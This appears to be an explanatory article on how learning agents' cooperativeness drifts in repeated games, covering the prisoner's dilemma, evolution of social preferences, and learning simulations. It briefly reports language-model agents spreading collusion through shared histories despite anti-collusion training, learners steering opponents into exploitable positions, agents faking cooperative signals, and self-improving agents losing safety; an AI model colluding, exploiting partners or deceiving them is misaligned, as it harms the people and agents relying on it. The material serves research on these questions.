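# How an agent's cooperativeness changes when it keeps learning alongside other learning agents

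## What it means for a learned social preference to drift

In game theory, an agent cooperates when it accepts a loss to give someone else a larger benefit. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. Programs often learn to cooperate through reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward and shift towards the actions that earned more of it. A developer can train a program until it cooperates, test it and then deploy it. But some programs keep learning after the test, and so do the programs they deal with. Each is then part of the environment the other is adapting to, which is called co-training, and the behaviour that passed the test may not last.

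Drift is a lasting change in how much an agent cooperates, or under what conditions, that results from learning while interacting with others and that nobody set as a goal. It can lead selfish agents to start cooperating as well as lead cooperative agents to stop.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on drift uses social dilemmas: situations in which each party gains by acting selfishly, although all of them lose if everyone does. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, set it out in terms of a cost and a benefit. A player who cooperates pays a cost c and gives the other player a benefit b, which is larger than c. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1 the payoffs are these, the player's own first and the partner's second:

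| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are material payoffs, meaning the points the game itself awards. Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. In a single game, a player who cares only about its own score therefore defects. Two such players score zero each, two points less than if both had cooperated.

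In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's past moves. A defection that gains a point now may lead the other player to stop cooperating for several rounds. A set of results that economists call the Folk Theorem shows that, over a long enough horizon, almost any payoffs that beat what each player could secure alone can form an equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing its strategy unilaterally. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria. The theorem does not predict which equilibrium a population will reach, as Wolfe and Plotkin point out, so one has to study how the players learn.

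Four strategies come up often. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore what the partner does. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Generous tit-for-tat does the same, but sometimes cooperates after a defection. Wolfe and Plotkin write each strategy as a pair of probabilities (p, q), where p is the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated and q is the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), and generous tit-for-tat is (1, q) with q between 0 and 1. Always-cooperate is (1, 1) and always-defect is (0, 0), with p equal to q because neither strategy responds to the partner.

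The difference p − q is the degree of reciprocity, which measures how strongly a player responds to its partner. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both always-cooperate and always-defect, because neither of those strategies responds to the partner at all.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) lists the properties that made tit-for-tat famous: defectors cannot exploit it for long, it cooperates with other conditional cooperators, it allows a return to cooperation after an accidental defection, and a partner can easily understand it. That return is difficult when both sides play tit-for-tat, because one mistaken defection can set off a long run of alternating retaliation. The usual remedy is a more generous strategy that sometimes cooperates even after the partner defects.

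### Social preference and effective cooperativeness

A social preference is the weight that an agent's objective gives to other agents' payoffs, or to fairness between them. In the simplest version, the agent tries to maximise

U = own payoff + w × partner's payoff.

A selfish agent has w = 0, and an agent with w = 1 values a point for its partner as much as a point for itself. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, instead weight the agent's own reward by 1 − α and its partner's by α, so α = 0.5 corresponds to w = 1.

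The effect of w in the game above is easy to work out. Cooperating changes the agent's utility by −c + wb, whatever the partner does in that round. Once w exceeds c/b, here one third, the agent prefers to cooperate even in a single game. People seem to fall short of that with strangers. Stanley, Zhang and L. (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, fitted utility functions to people's choices and found that most put a reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weight their own roughly nine times more. On the simple formula, someone with w = 1/9 would still defect in this game, and would cooperate only if the benefit were more than nine times the cost. (The fitted functions also include aversion to inequality, which the simple formula leaves out.)

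Effective cooperativeness is how much an agent actually cooperates, and under what conditions, whatever its objective. An agent with w = 0 will keep cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner because that earns it the most. An agent with w = 1 will cooperate even with a partner that always defects, since each such round adds −1 + 3 = 2 to its utility. Both agents would look the same to an observer who saw them play only with a tit-for-tat partner, because both would cooperate steadily.

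Learning can widen the gap between preference and behaviour. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 naive learners, which improve their own payoff while treating their partners as fixed. Each player repeatedly adjusted its own p and q in whichever direction most raised its payoff against the current population. When all the players learned at the same speed, the population ended at always-defect. When their speeds varied, it approached generous tit-for-tat and earned nearly the payoffs of full cooperation. The players' social preference was zero throughout, but their effective cooperativeness fell in the first case and rose in the second.

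A language model's w is harder to measure because an engineer cannot look it up and has to estimate it from the model's choices. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, note that cooperation may reflect concern for the other player, calculated reciprocity or a mistaken model of the opponent, while apparent selfishness may come from planning too few steps ahead. They gave language models 15 preference tests of the kind behavioural economists use and had them play three social dilemmas. The preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict play in the dilemmas. Estimates from one dilemma did help somewhat to predict play in the others, so there is probably something reasonably stable to measure. But a change in how a model plays is, on its own, weak evidence that its preference has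 changed.

### Where a change can sit

If an agent or a group of agents has become more or less cooperative, the change can sit in four places.

A social preference can be stored in the reward function, the formula that scores the agent during training. Peysakhovich and Lerer manually raised α, the weight on the partner's payoff, from 0 to 0.5 for one agent of a pair. The game rewarded joint effort but penalized an agent that made the effort alone, and the change made both agents more likely to learn to cooperate. A deliberate edit like this is not drift, but α could also change without anyone intending it if an outer process kept retuning it towards whatever value earned the most material payoff.

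Change can also occur in the policy weights, the numbers a network uses to turn observations into actions. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several open language models to maximise their own payoffs in the IPD. All the models began with payoffs above the level of mutual defection, and their payoffs fell towards that level while the reward function stayed the same.

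An agent whose weights are frozen can still change its behavior when its memory or prompt changes, which is called in-context adaptation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same language model play each other for up to 500 rounds and varied how much of the history they could see. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw the last two rounds and in 20.6% when it saw the last 80. However, in 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at 95% or above at every memory length. Most models also cooperated far more with two rounds of history than with none.

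Finally, drift can occur in the make-up of a population in which successful agents get copied. The population's average can change even though no single agent does. Wolfe and Plotkin describe earlier simulations of this kind, in which populations usually ended in unconditional defection. Occasionally, though, tit-for-tat gained enough ground for generous tit-for-tat to follow, and generous tit-for-tat then resisted defectors.

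Real systems mix these. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained language models not to collude, then let groups of eight play a game with a shared record of who had colluded and what it had earned them. The weights stayed fixed, yet imitation spread through the prompt. Where two or four colluders were enough for success, collusion climbed from round to round; where it took six or eight, early failures acted as a deterrent. (Collusion is cooperation among the agents too, though not a kind their developers wanted.)

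Drift is harder to repair when it is in the model's weights than when it is in the history the model sees. Liu and colleagues restored much of the lost cooperation by replacing the visible history with invented cooperative records, without changing the model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which sorts unintended changes in self-improving agents by whether they occur in the model, memory, tools or workflow, reports that light safety training after self-training did not fully return the models to their initial level of safety.

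Three training settings recur in work on drift, and each affects cooperativeness differently. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its partner changes whenever it does. In population training, it meets many different agents, and which behavior earns the most reward depends on the mix. In opponent shaping, it accounts for how its own actions change what its partner learns. Piche and colleagues note that LOLA, an early opponent-shaping method, learned tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and that a later one steered its opponents into positions where it could exploit them.

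### A ten-round test

Suppose a developer tests whether an agent is cooperative by having it play ten rounds of the game above with a partner that always cooperates. An always-cooperate agent cooperates in all ten rounds, and so does a tit-for-tat agent, because it never sees a defection to copy. If the partner always defects instead, the always-cooperate agent still cooperates ten times, but the tit-for-tat agent cooperates only in the first round. The table adds the other two strategies, including a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in three, and gives the total a partner would collect from each.

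| Agent under test | Cooperates, partner cooperating | Cooperates, partner defecting | Partner's total if it always cooperates | Partner's total if it always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 1 | 20 | 3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 10 | 4 on average | 20 | 12 on average |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The first three agents produce identical results with a cooperating partner, but they can have different effects on a partner that learns. Against always-cooperate, a learning partner collects 30 points by defecting and 20 by cooperating, so it learns to defect. Against tit-for-tat, it collects 3 points by defecting and 20 by cooperating, so it learns to cooperate. (If it knows that the tenth round is the last, it can collect 21 by cooperating nine times and then defecting, since tit-for-tat has no chance to retaliate.) What a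 partner learns depends on how much the agent reciprocates, and the ten rounds with a cooperator don't show this.

Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same pattern in a richer game. In Coins, two players move on a small grid and earn a point for every coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player two points. They built one agent that simply cooperates and another, amTFT, that adapts tit-for-tat to games where no single move counts as "defect". amTFT estimates how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. When the running total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly long enough to make the departure a net loss, then cooperates again.

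The two agents score similarly when paired with copies of themselves, with the pure cooperator averaging 68 points a game and amTFT 63. But a partner who cooperates instead of playing selfishly loses 41 points against the pure cooperator and gains 33 against amTFT. The researchers then held each agent fixed as a "teacher" and trained a new, selfish learner against it. The learner came to exploit the pure cooperator but to cooperate with amTFT, and both earned more when it cooperated.

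In that experiment the teacher was frozen. If the agent under test also learns, its partner's new behavior affects what it learns. An always-cooperate agent whose partner has learned to defect now loses a point every round. A naive learner will start defecting to stop the loss, and the pair ends in mutual defection although neither agent's objective has changed. Tit-for-tat does better because its partner has learned to cooperate. But while both sides cooperate without mistakes, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate both earn two points a round, so the payoffs don't reinforce the readiness to retaliate. Further training could weaken that readiness until the partner could gain by defecting again. Until then, a repeat of the test with a cooperating partner would still show ten out of ten.

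## Economic theory: which social preferences survive when material payoff decides

If high scorers multiply and low scorers die out, selfish agents can be expected to take over only under certain assumptions, chiefly that agents meet at random and cannot see each other's preferences. An agent that gives weight to its partner's payoff sometimes passes up points it could have had, so under these assumptions that weight should shrink until only selfish agents remain. Economists have studied this argument since the early 1990s, mostly with people and firms in mind.

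The economists' method, the indirect evolutionary approach, comes from a 1992 paper by Güth and Yaari. Standard evolutionary game theory assumes each individual is programmed with an action, and the actions with the highest payoffs spread. In the indirect approach, individuals have preferences instead, and each chooses the action that best satisfies them. Material payoff then determines which preferences spread, regardless of how satisfied the individuals are.

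In the short run, preferences stay fixed, and players adjust to one another until each is doing as well as it can by its own preferences. In the long run, the mix of preferences changes. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, explicitly assume that behaviour settles before the mix has noticeably changed. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, require only that preference types with a higher average payoff grow faster. A type can grow because successful individuals have more descendants, because others imitate them, or because they take part in a larger share of all interactions without becoming more numerous.

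### A worked example

Two partners each choose how much effort to put in. Player 1's material payoff is

x1 + 0.25·x1·x2 − x1²/2,

and player 2's is the same with the roles exchanged. The first term is what effort produces by itself and the last is its cost, which rises faster and faster. The middle term makes each player's effort more productive the harder the other works.

A selfish player's best effort is 1 plus 0.25 times its partner's effort. Two selfish players therefore settle at an effort of 4/3 and earn 0.889 each. If both chose an effort of 2, each would earn 1, but either could then gain by reducing its effort, so this is a mild social dilemma.

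If player 1 now puts a weight of 0.2 on its partner's payoff, its preferred effort rises to 1 plus 0.3 times its partner's effort. If player 2 can see the weight, the efforts settle at 1.405 for player 1 and 1.351 for player 2, and player 1 earns 0.893, more than when it was selfish. If player 2 cannot see the weight and keeps its effort at 4/3, player 1 chooses an effort of 1.4 and earns 0.887, less than when it was selfish.

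Heifetz and colleagues explain such results by separating two effects of a preference on a player's payoff. The direct effect comes from the change in the player's own behaviour, and it is always a loss. For small departures from the best effort the loss is very small, because payoff is nearly flat around its maximum. Here player 1 departs from its best effort by 0.067 and loses half the square of that, about 0.002. The indirect effect comes from the partner's response. Player 2 works harder because player 1 does, and player 1 gains more from this than it loses directly. When player 2 cannot see the preference, it does not respond to it, so player 1 has only the loss.

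A preference that others can see therefore works as a commitment, because a player who cares about its partner doesn't want to ease off once the partner has raised its effort. A selfish player 1 would gain by easing off, so player 2 would have no reason to believe its promise to work at 1.4.

In this pair the selfish player 2 earns even more, 0.913. Altruism spreads even though the selfish player earns more in every mixed pair, because selection depends on how the two types do against the same partners. Against a selfish partner, an altruist earns 0.893 and a selfish player 0.889. Against an altruist with the same weight, an altruist earns 0.918 and a selfish player 0.913.

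The result reverses when 0.25 becomes −0.25, so that each player's effort makes the other's less productive, as when two firms compete for the same customers. An altruist works less to spare its partner, and the partner responds by working harder, which hurts the altruist. A spiteful player, who puts a negative weight on the partner's payoff, works harder than would maximize its own payoff given the partner's effort, and the partner responds by working less. The table gives player 1's payoff against a selfish partner.

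| Player 1's weight on partner's payoff | Efforts help each other, weight seen | Efforts help each other, weight unseen | Efforts hurt each other, weight seen | Efforts hurt each other, weight unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.893 | 0.887 | 0.317 | 0.319 |
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| −0.2 | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.321 | 0.319 |

The differences are small, but they can add up under selection. If players can see one another's weights and their efforts help each other, no other weight can beat 1/3. A population with that weight earns 0.938 a head, up from 0.889 when everyone was selfish. When efforts hurt each other, the corresponding weight is −0.2, and earnings fall from 0.320 to 0.313. So when preferences are visible, selection can make a population more or less cooperative, depending on the game.

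### What players can see of each other

The result in the example is typical. Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player, provided others can see it. Selection by payoff then never leads the population to pure payoff maximisation. The distortion can be altruism, spite, overconfidence or a concern for status. The theorem doesn't determine which direction of distortion selection favours, for example whether it favours altruism or spite.

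The proof covers games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as levels of effort, and settle on a choice inside the range rather than at either end. It does not cover games with only two actions, where a slight change in preferences may not change what players do. It also does not cover infinitely repeated games such as the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the Folk Theorem leaves open which equilibrium a small change in preferences would lead to.

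The standard results for one-shot games with a finite list of actions come from Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007). In their model, members of one large population meet at random, and any preference may arise by mutation. Each player sees its partner's preferences with probability p, and otherwise knows only how common each preference is in the population. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends this set-up to players from separate populations, such as buyers who always meet sellers.

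When p is 1, so that players always observe each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes can be stable, meaning those with the highest payoff that two players choosing the same strategy can reach. Mutants can disrupt an inefficient outcome through a kind of secret handshake. Suppose a population always defects, and a mutant defects against the incumbents but cooperates with other mutants. It earns as much as the incumbents do when matched with them and more when matched with another mutant, so it spreads. When p is 0, mutants cannot recognise each other and lose this advantage.

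*Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (Ely and Yilankaya, 2001) shows that when selection acts only on the actions individuals choose, the population's overall play must be a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by material payoffs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that means everyone defects. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) asked when selfish preferences themselves are stable under these conditions. According to Tu and Juang's summary, they are stable in a vast range of settings, provided that the groups in which people interact are small relative to the population, so that players are very uncertain about whom they will meet.

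Agents can play a Nash equilibrium without being selfish, though. An unselfish preference that never changes what an agent does has no effect on its material payoff, so selection on payoff doesn't act against it. Such preferences can therefore survive, and may affect behavior again when the situation changes.

The results for p = 0 are also fragile. Tu and Juang give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable for any positive p. The same reasoning applies to the game from the first section, where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. Mutants who cooperate only when they recognise another mutant can do better than defectors. Each recognises the other with probability p, so when two mutants meet, each loses p points and receives 3p on average. At p = 0.1 that is a net gain of 0.2 points per meeting, and mutants lose nothing against anyone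 else. But mutual cooperation isn't stable at such a low p either, because only Nash equilibria can be stable. Tu and Juang also cite Pardo (2017), who found that mutual defection becomes stable again if what players see is wrong often enough.

Even partial or noisy observation of preferences can keep selfishness from taking over in continuous games as well. Heifetz and colleagues study players who may misjudge the return on their own effort and who observe each other's bias with some random error. As long as the error is bounded, so that an unbiased player can be distinguished from a sufficiently biased one, the population does not converge to unbiased players.

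A preference can also become visible through behaviour, which matters a good deal for agents that learn. Heifetz and colleagues note that in important classes of games, players can reach an equilibrium without seeing one another's payoffs, by repeatedly adjusting to what the other does. In the worked example, suppose player 2 cannot see player 1's weight but can see its effort of 1.4. Player 2's best reply is 1.35, and player 1 responds with 1.405. Both efforts are already close to what they would have been if player 2 had seen the weight.

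This works only if the two players stay together long enough and player 2 adjusts to player 1 in particular. If player 2 instead learns from the average effort of everyone it meets, one unusual partner barely changes what player 2 does. The altruist then bears the whole direct loss in payoff, while the small indirect gain goes to the entire population.

### Who meets whom

Hidden preferences can also survive if agents tend to meet their own type, a pattern called assortative matching. For example, relatives live near each other, and imitators often interact with the people they imitate. Suppose rare cooperators in a population of defectors meet one another with probability r. In the same game, each cooperator earns 3r − 1 on average and the defectors earn about zero, so cooperation spreads once r exceeds 1/3, even if agents can't recognise each other's type.

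Alger and Weibull (2013) worked out which preference this favours in general. They call it *homo moralis*. Such a player maximises

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way.

Selection favours the κ that equals the degree of assortativity, which is roughly the r above. When matching is purely random, this κ is zero and the player is selfish. A player with κ = 1 always does what would be best if everyone did it. In the first section's prisoner's dilemma, *homo moralis* cooperates once κ exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as for w. But a player with a high w cares how its partner fares, whereas *homo moralis* considers what would happen if both acted alike.

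Alger and Weibull took the degree of assortativity as given. In a paper revised in August 2026, Wang and Wu instead let agents choose their partners. Any two agents may leave their current partners and pair up if both strictly gain. A matched pair can also agree to take turns in different roles, as long as neither wants to break the agreement. A preference type is "dominant" if, in every arrangement that no pair wants to leave, it earns at least as much as any single rival type, however common the rival is.

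They illustrate the problem with a game in which both players get 3 if both choose y. If only one chooses y, that player gets 8 and the one who chooses x gets 2. The best a pair can do is take turns choosing x, for an average of 5 each. Selfish players can't keep this up, because whoever is supposed to choose x gets more by choosing y, so both stay at 3. Players who care only about the pair's total will choose x. But they don't mind how the total is divided, so some always get 2 while a less generous partner gets 8.

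In the prisoner's dilemma of the first section, by contrast, the highest total payoff is split evenly. Wang and Wu's conditions imply that a concern for the total (w = 1) is dominant in this game when types are visible, and that another type can beat selfishness.

Two kinds of preference do well in every game studied, as long as agents can see each other's types. "Morally constrained selfish" players want the highest total payoff for the pair first, and then the largest possible share of it for themselves. "Parochial efficient" players also want the highest total, but only when matched with their own type, and they get no utility from any other match.

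When types are hidden and agents see only partly informative labels, only the parochial type keeps its advantage. Wang and Wu explain the difference with the example of a player who gets 2 in its current match while its partner gets 4. The player could propose a new match to someone with its own label, in which they would take turns and average 3 each. But others with the same label might accept the proposal and then play badly. If fewer than half of those with the label share its type, a morally constrained player could expect less than 2 from switching, so it stays with its current partner. A parochial player places no value on its current match, so any chance of meeting its own type is an improvement.

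This favors cooperation within a type, but not cooperation in general. A parochial agent does not care how outsiders fare, so testing it with an outsider would not show how it behaves with its own type. The cooperating group can also include more than one type. Wang and Wu construct a stable population of two types, each of which cares only about the other. Members of the same type would defect against each other, but in equilibrium they never meet.

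The theory assumes that agents have a great deal of freedom to leave and re-pair. It also compares payoffs in settled arrangements without modeling how agents would reach them. Wang and Wu suggest that agents could sort themselves gradually, as each change of partner reveals something about the agent who made it, but they offer this as an informal interpretation.

### Preferences that evolve together with deception

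If visible preferences bring an advantage, agents can gain by faking them. A mimic that signals a wish to cooperate and then defects gets that advantage without giving up the payoff from defecting. Models that assume preferences are visible leave this out. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) therefore lets the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences.

Each individual in their model has a preference and a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels subtract more from its payoff. When two individuals of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other. If it does, it sees its opponent's preferences perfectly and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver intends to do. When deception fails, or the two have the same level, both see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences.

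Heller and Mohlin find that, in games without exact coincidences among the payoffs, any stable population must play efficiently in every match, even when the ability to deceive lowers an agent's payoff only slightly. A population that always defects remains vulnerable to the secret handshake, because mutants of the same level can recognise each other and cooperate. This assumes that agents of equal level can observe each other's preferences, an assumption Heller and Mohlin relax in an extension.

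Whether the efficient outcome is stable depends on the cost of deception. A deceiver who gains g from defecting on a cooperator, and succeeds with probability q, comes out ahead if q × g exceeds the cost of the extra sophistication. Heller and Mohlin therefore divide the cost of each level of sophistication by its chance of deceiving the least sophisticated opponent, and call the lowest such ratio the effective cost of deception. In games where players can punish each other, cooperation is stable if the gain from defecting is below this effective cost and unstable if it is above.

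Suppose defecting on a cooperator gains one point and the extra sophistication needed to deceive takes away 0.3 points. If deception works half the time, an agent loses 0.6 points for each successful deception, which is less than the one point it gains, so cooperation is not stable. If deception works one time in five, the loss is 1.5 points and cooperation can last. When deception works half the time, defection is not stable either, so a population playing the prisoner's dilemma would have no stable state.

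### From selection to training

Part of this theory applies to artificial agents almost unchanged. Developers and users keep the agents that score well and drop those that don't, which is selection by payoff even if nobody intends it to affect social preferences. Heifetz and colleagues also apply their theorem to delegation, concluding that in almost every game a player gains by sending a delegate whose preferences differ from its own, if opponents can see those preferences. Someone who chooses an agent's objective is in much the same position. Going by the worked example, they would be tempted to choose a considerate agent where efforts help each other and an aggressive one where efforts hurt each other.

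The results on hidden preferences also apply here, since a partner usually cannot inspect a model's objective. Even the developer has trouble identifying it, as Abels and colleagues' attempts to estimate it from games showed. Partners may learn something about it from the agent's reputation, its past moves or the name of the underlying model, but a mimic would fake these same signals.

Population size also matters. Most theory assumes very large populations, but a market may contain only a few widely used models. Heller and Mohlin point out that spiteful behaviour can evolve in finite populations. In a small group, a player can improve its relative standing by lowering a rival's score, even if its own score also falls somewhat.

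A trained model also takes the same parameters into many different games. *Smart Transformations* (2015) extends the indirect approach from a single game to a class of games, and finds that payoff maximisation can be unstable in that setting under simple assumptions about what players believe. But the stable degree of altruism depends on the game. If the players in the worked example had to use one altruism weight in both versions of the game, and met each version equally often, the stable weight would be about 0.15, which is too low for one version and too high for the other. Wang and Wu show that for any fixed weight above 0 and below 1, there is some game in which another type can beat it.

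The picture of fixed types whose numbers rise and fall carries over least well. Training changes a single agent, and it can remove a trait that selection would have kept. In the worked example, the altruist's effort is 1.405 and its partner's is 1.351. If a developer now trains the altruist's policy on material payoff while the partner's effort is held fixed, the altruist's payoff changes with its own effort at a rate of 1 + 0.25 × 1.351 − 1.405, or about −0.07. Training therefore lowers its effort. The partner responds by lowering its own, and the pair drifts back to an effort of 4/3 and a payoff of 0.889 each.

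Selection would have favoured this agent, because it scored higher than a selfish agent did against the same partner. A naive learner gives up the advantage because its updates take account only of the direct effect. (Opponent shaping is a way of bringing the indirect effect back in.)

If the weight of 0.2 is instead part of the reward function, training keeps the effort at 1.405. An outer process that retunes the weight according to material payoff, like the one imagined earlier for Peysakhovich and Lerer's α, would then come closest to what the economists describe. It could raise or lower the weight, depending on the game and on how much partners respond.

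Two further assumptions are doubtful for trained agents. The first, typical of indirect models, is that agents always play a Nash equilibrium of their subjective preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, objects that this artificially restricts the strategies agents might use. A network midway through training may also be far from any equilibrium. The second assumption, the separation of timescales, is hard to defend when two agents train together, since neither waits for the other's behaviour to settle. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) proposes that selection can act on how agents learn instead of on what they want.

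## What selfish learning does to cooperation in small repeated games

Two selfish learners who play the iterated prisoner's dilemma only with each other usually end up defecting, but in a large population of equally selfish learners, nearly everyone may end up cooperating. Both results come from models in which a player's strategy is just two to five probabilities, so researchers can follow the learning step by step and sometimes prove where it leads. Most of the players described below have no social preference (w = 0), and only their effective cooperativeness changes.

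### When more cooperation pays

Wolfe and Plotkin call the (p, q) strategies from the first section reactive because each move depends only on the partner's last one. Their players learn by gradient ascent, always adjusting p and q in the direction that most raises the payoff. The learning rate sets the size of each step.

To see which way a player will go, suppose that over a long game player 1 cooperates in a share x1 of the rounds and player 2 in a share x2. Player 1's average payoff per round is

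b·x2 − c·x1.

Player 2 cooperates with probability q2 after a defection. After a cooperation the probability is higher by its degree of reciprocity, r2 = p2 − q2. Therefore

x2 = q2 + r2·x1.

If player 1 cooperates in one more round out of a hundred, it loses c. Player 2 responds by cooperating in r2 more rounds out of a hundred, each worth b to player 1. The extra cooperation therefore changes player 1's total payoff by b·r2 − c, which is positive only if r2 is greater than c/b. A selfish learner raises both p and q when r2 is above this threshold and lowers both when r2 is below it.

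The threshold depends only on how strongly player 2 responds to player 1, not on player 1's own strategy or how often player 2 cooperates. A partner who always cooperates has r2 = 0, so each time player 1 cooperates, it loses the full c and gains nothing in return. Player 1 therefore learns to defect against an unconditional cooperator.

Player 1's strategy does affect how quickly it changes. The full expressions for the change in payoff are

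for a small increase in p1: (b·r2 − c) × x2 / (1 − r1·r2)

for a small increase in q1: (b·r2 − c) × (1 − x2) / (1 − r1·r2).

The value of p1 matters only in rounds after player 2 has cooperated, which is why x2 appears, and q1 matters only in the other rounds. Dividing by 1 − r1·r2 accounts for the feedback between two responsive players, in which one extra act of cooperation encourages another, which encourages a third.

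The table shows what a learner at p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 would learn from four partners. Here b = 1 and c = 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5.

| Partner (p, q) | Partner's degree of reciprocity | Share of rounds in which partner cooperates | Payoff change per unit of p | Payoff change per unit of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.65 | +0.38 | +0.20 |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
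| Always-cooperate (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Always-defect (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes the learner to about (0.94, 0.32) against the partner at (0.9, 0.1), and to about (0.89, 0.29) against the one at (0.6, 0.3).

Partners that always cooperate and partners that always defect both push the learner towards defection, but they change different parts of its strategy. A partner that always defects lowers only q, because the learner never has a cooperative move to respond to. After long exposure the learner is at (0.9, 0), which is close to tit-for-tat, and it would still cooperate with anyone who cooperated first. With a partner that always cooperates, only p falls, and the learner heads towards (0, 0.3), where it never reciprocates cooperation.

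### From random strategies to defection or generosity

In Wolfe and Plotkin's main simulations, with the same b and c, 2,500 players start with random values of p and q between 0.001 and 0.999, limits that represent a small rate of error. At every step, each player plays all the others and then adjusts its strategy. When all players have a learning rate of 0.2, the population ends at always-defect, but when the rates range from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average, it approaches generous tit-for-tat.

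The two populations start out much alike. Because p and q are drawn from the same range, average reciprocity is about zero, and payoffs push everyone to lower both. In the mixed population, the fast learners soon stop forgiving, and many of them end up near always-defect while the slow learners have barely changed. By the time the slow learners start to change noticeably, they are mostly playing defectors. This lowers their forgiveness, q, but barely changes p; in a population made up entirely of defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that began with a high p therefore keeps it and ends up close to tit-for-tat.

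Every population in the simulations passes through a period when q is at its minimum for everyone. The outcome then depends mainly on how many players still have a high p. Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by switching the learning rates at that point. A population that had arrived with mixed rates went on to generous tit-for-tat when they switched everyone to the same, sufficiently low rate, and a population that had arrived with equal rates went to always-defect when they switched it to mixed rates.

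They also prove conditions under which p must rise or fall for everyone. Suppose nobody forgives and every player uses either tit-for-tat or always-defect. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, their condition for a general rise in p holds once about a third of the players use tit-for-tat, provided q stays at its minimum. The simulated populations don't split so neatly into two strategies, and neither meets any of the conditions when it first reaches the unforgiving state. The equal-rate population meets the condition for universal defection by step 1,900.

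In the mixed population, the players near tit-for-tat become more forgiving before any of the defectors change. Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make mistakes lose many rounds to retaliation, so each gains a lot from a little forgiveness. As the number of forgiving players grows, the defectors also start to gain from cooperating. By step 5,800, every player's p is at its maximum and the average q is 0.41.

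Forgiveness keeps rising while the other players' degree of reciprocity is above c/b. But greater forgiveness lowers the degree of reciprocity, so the rise stops when q reaches about 0.5. A player whose partners are exactly at the threshold neither gains nor loses by changing its strategy. If the whole population is at the threshold, each player earns 0.499 a round, compared with 0.4995 if everyone tried to cooperate unconditionally and 0.0005 if everyone tried to defect.

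Near this point, some of the most forgiving players lower p and begin to exploit the rest. Most of the others then become less forgiving, which makes exploitation less profitable, and nearly all the exploiters return to full reciprocity. One player moves back and forth for longer, in gradually shrinking swings. Retaliation persists here because some players occasionally exploit others.

A population at generous tit-for-tat can also collapse by becoming too generous. If all the players forgive slightly more often, their degree of reciprocity falls below c/b, and each does better by cooperating less. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population with equal learning rates never recovers from this. They also shifted the strategies of random fractions of the population by random amounts, 500 times for each type of population. No player ever returned to full reciprocity when learning rates were equal,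 but every player did every time when rates were mixed, because the slow learners again kept a high p while the others' p fell.

Like variation in learning rates, random noise can preserve cooperation. When Wolfe and Plotkin added a little noise to each learning step, a population with equal learning rates also ended near generous tit-for-tat, although an isolated pair of noisy learners still ended in mutual defection. Cooperation was more common when b was larger relative to c. In populations of 1,000, the outcome was almost always the same for a given set of conditions, but in populations of 10 it depended heavily on chance.

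The main model differs considerably from how real agents train. Its players compute exactly how a change in strategy would do against the entire population, whereas a real learner would estimate this from its interactions with a sample of partners. The noise experiment suggests that sampling might help, but Wolfe and Plotkin say its effect is unknown. The players also have fixed learning rates and remember only their partner's last move. This short memory rules out some strategies, including extortionate ones, that could change the path of learning.

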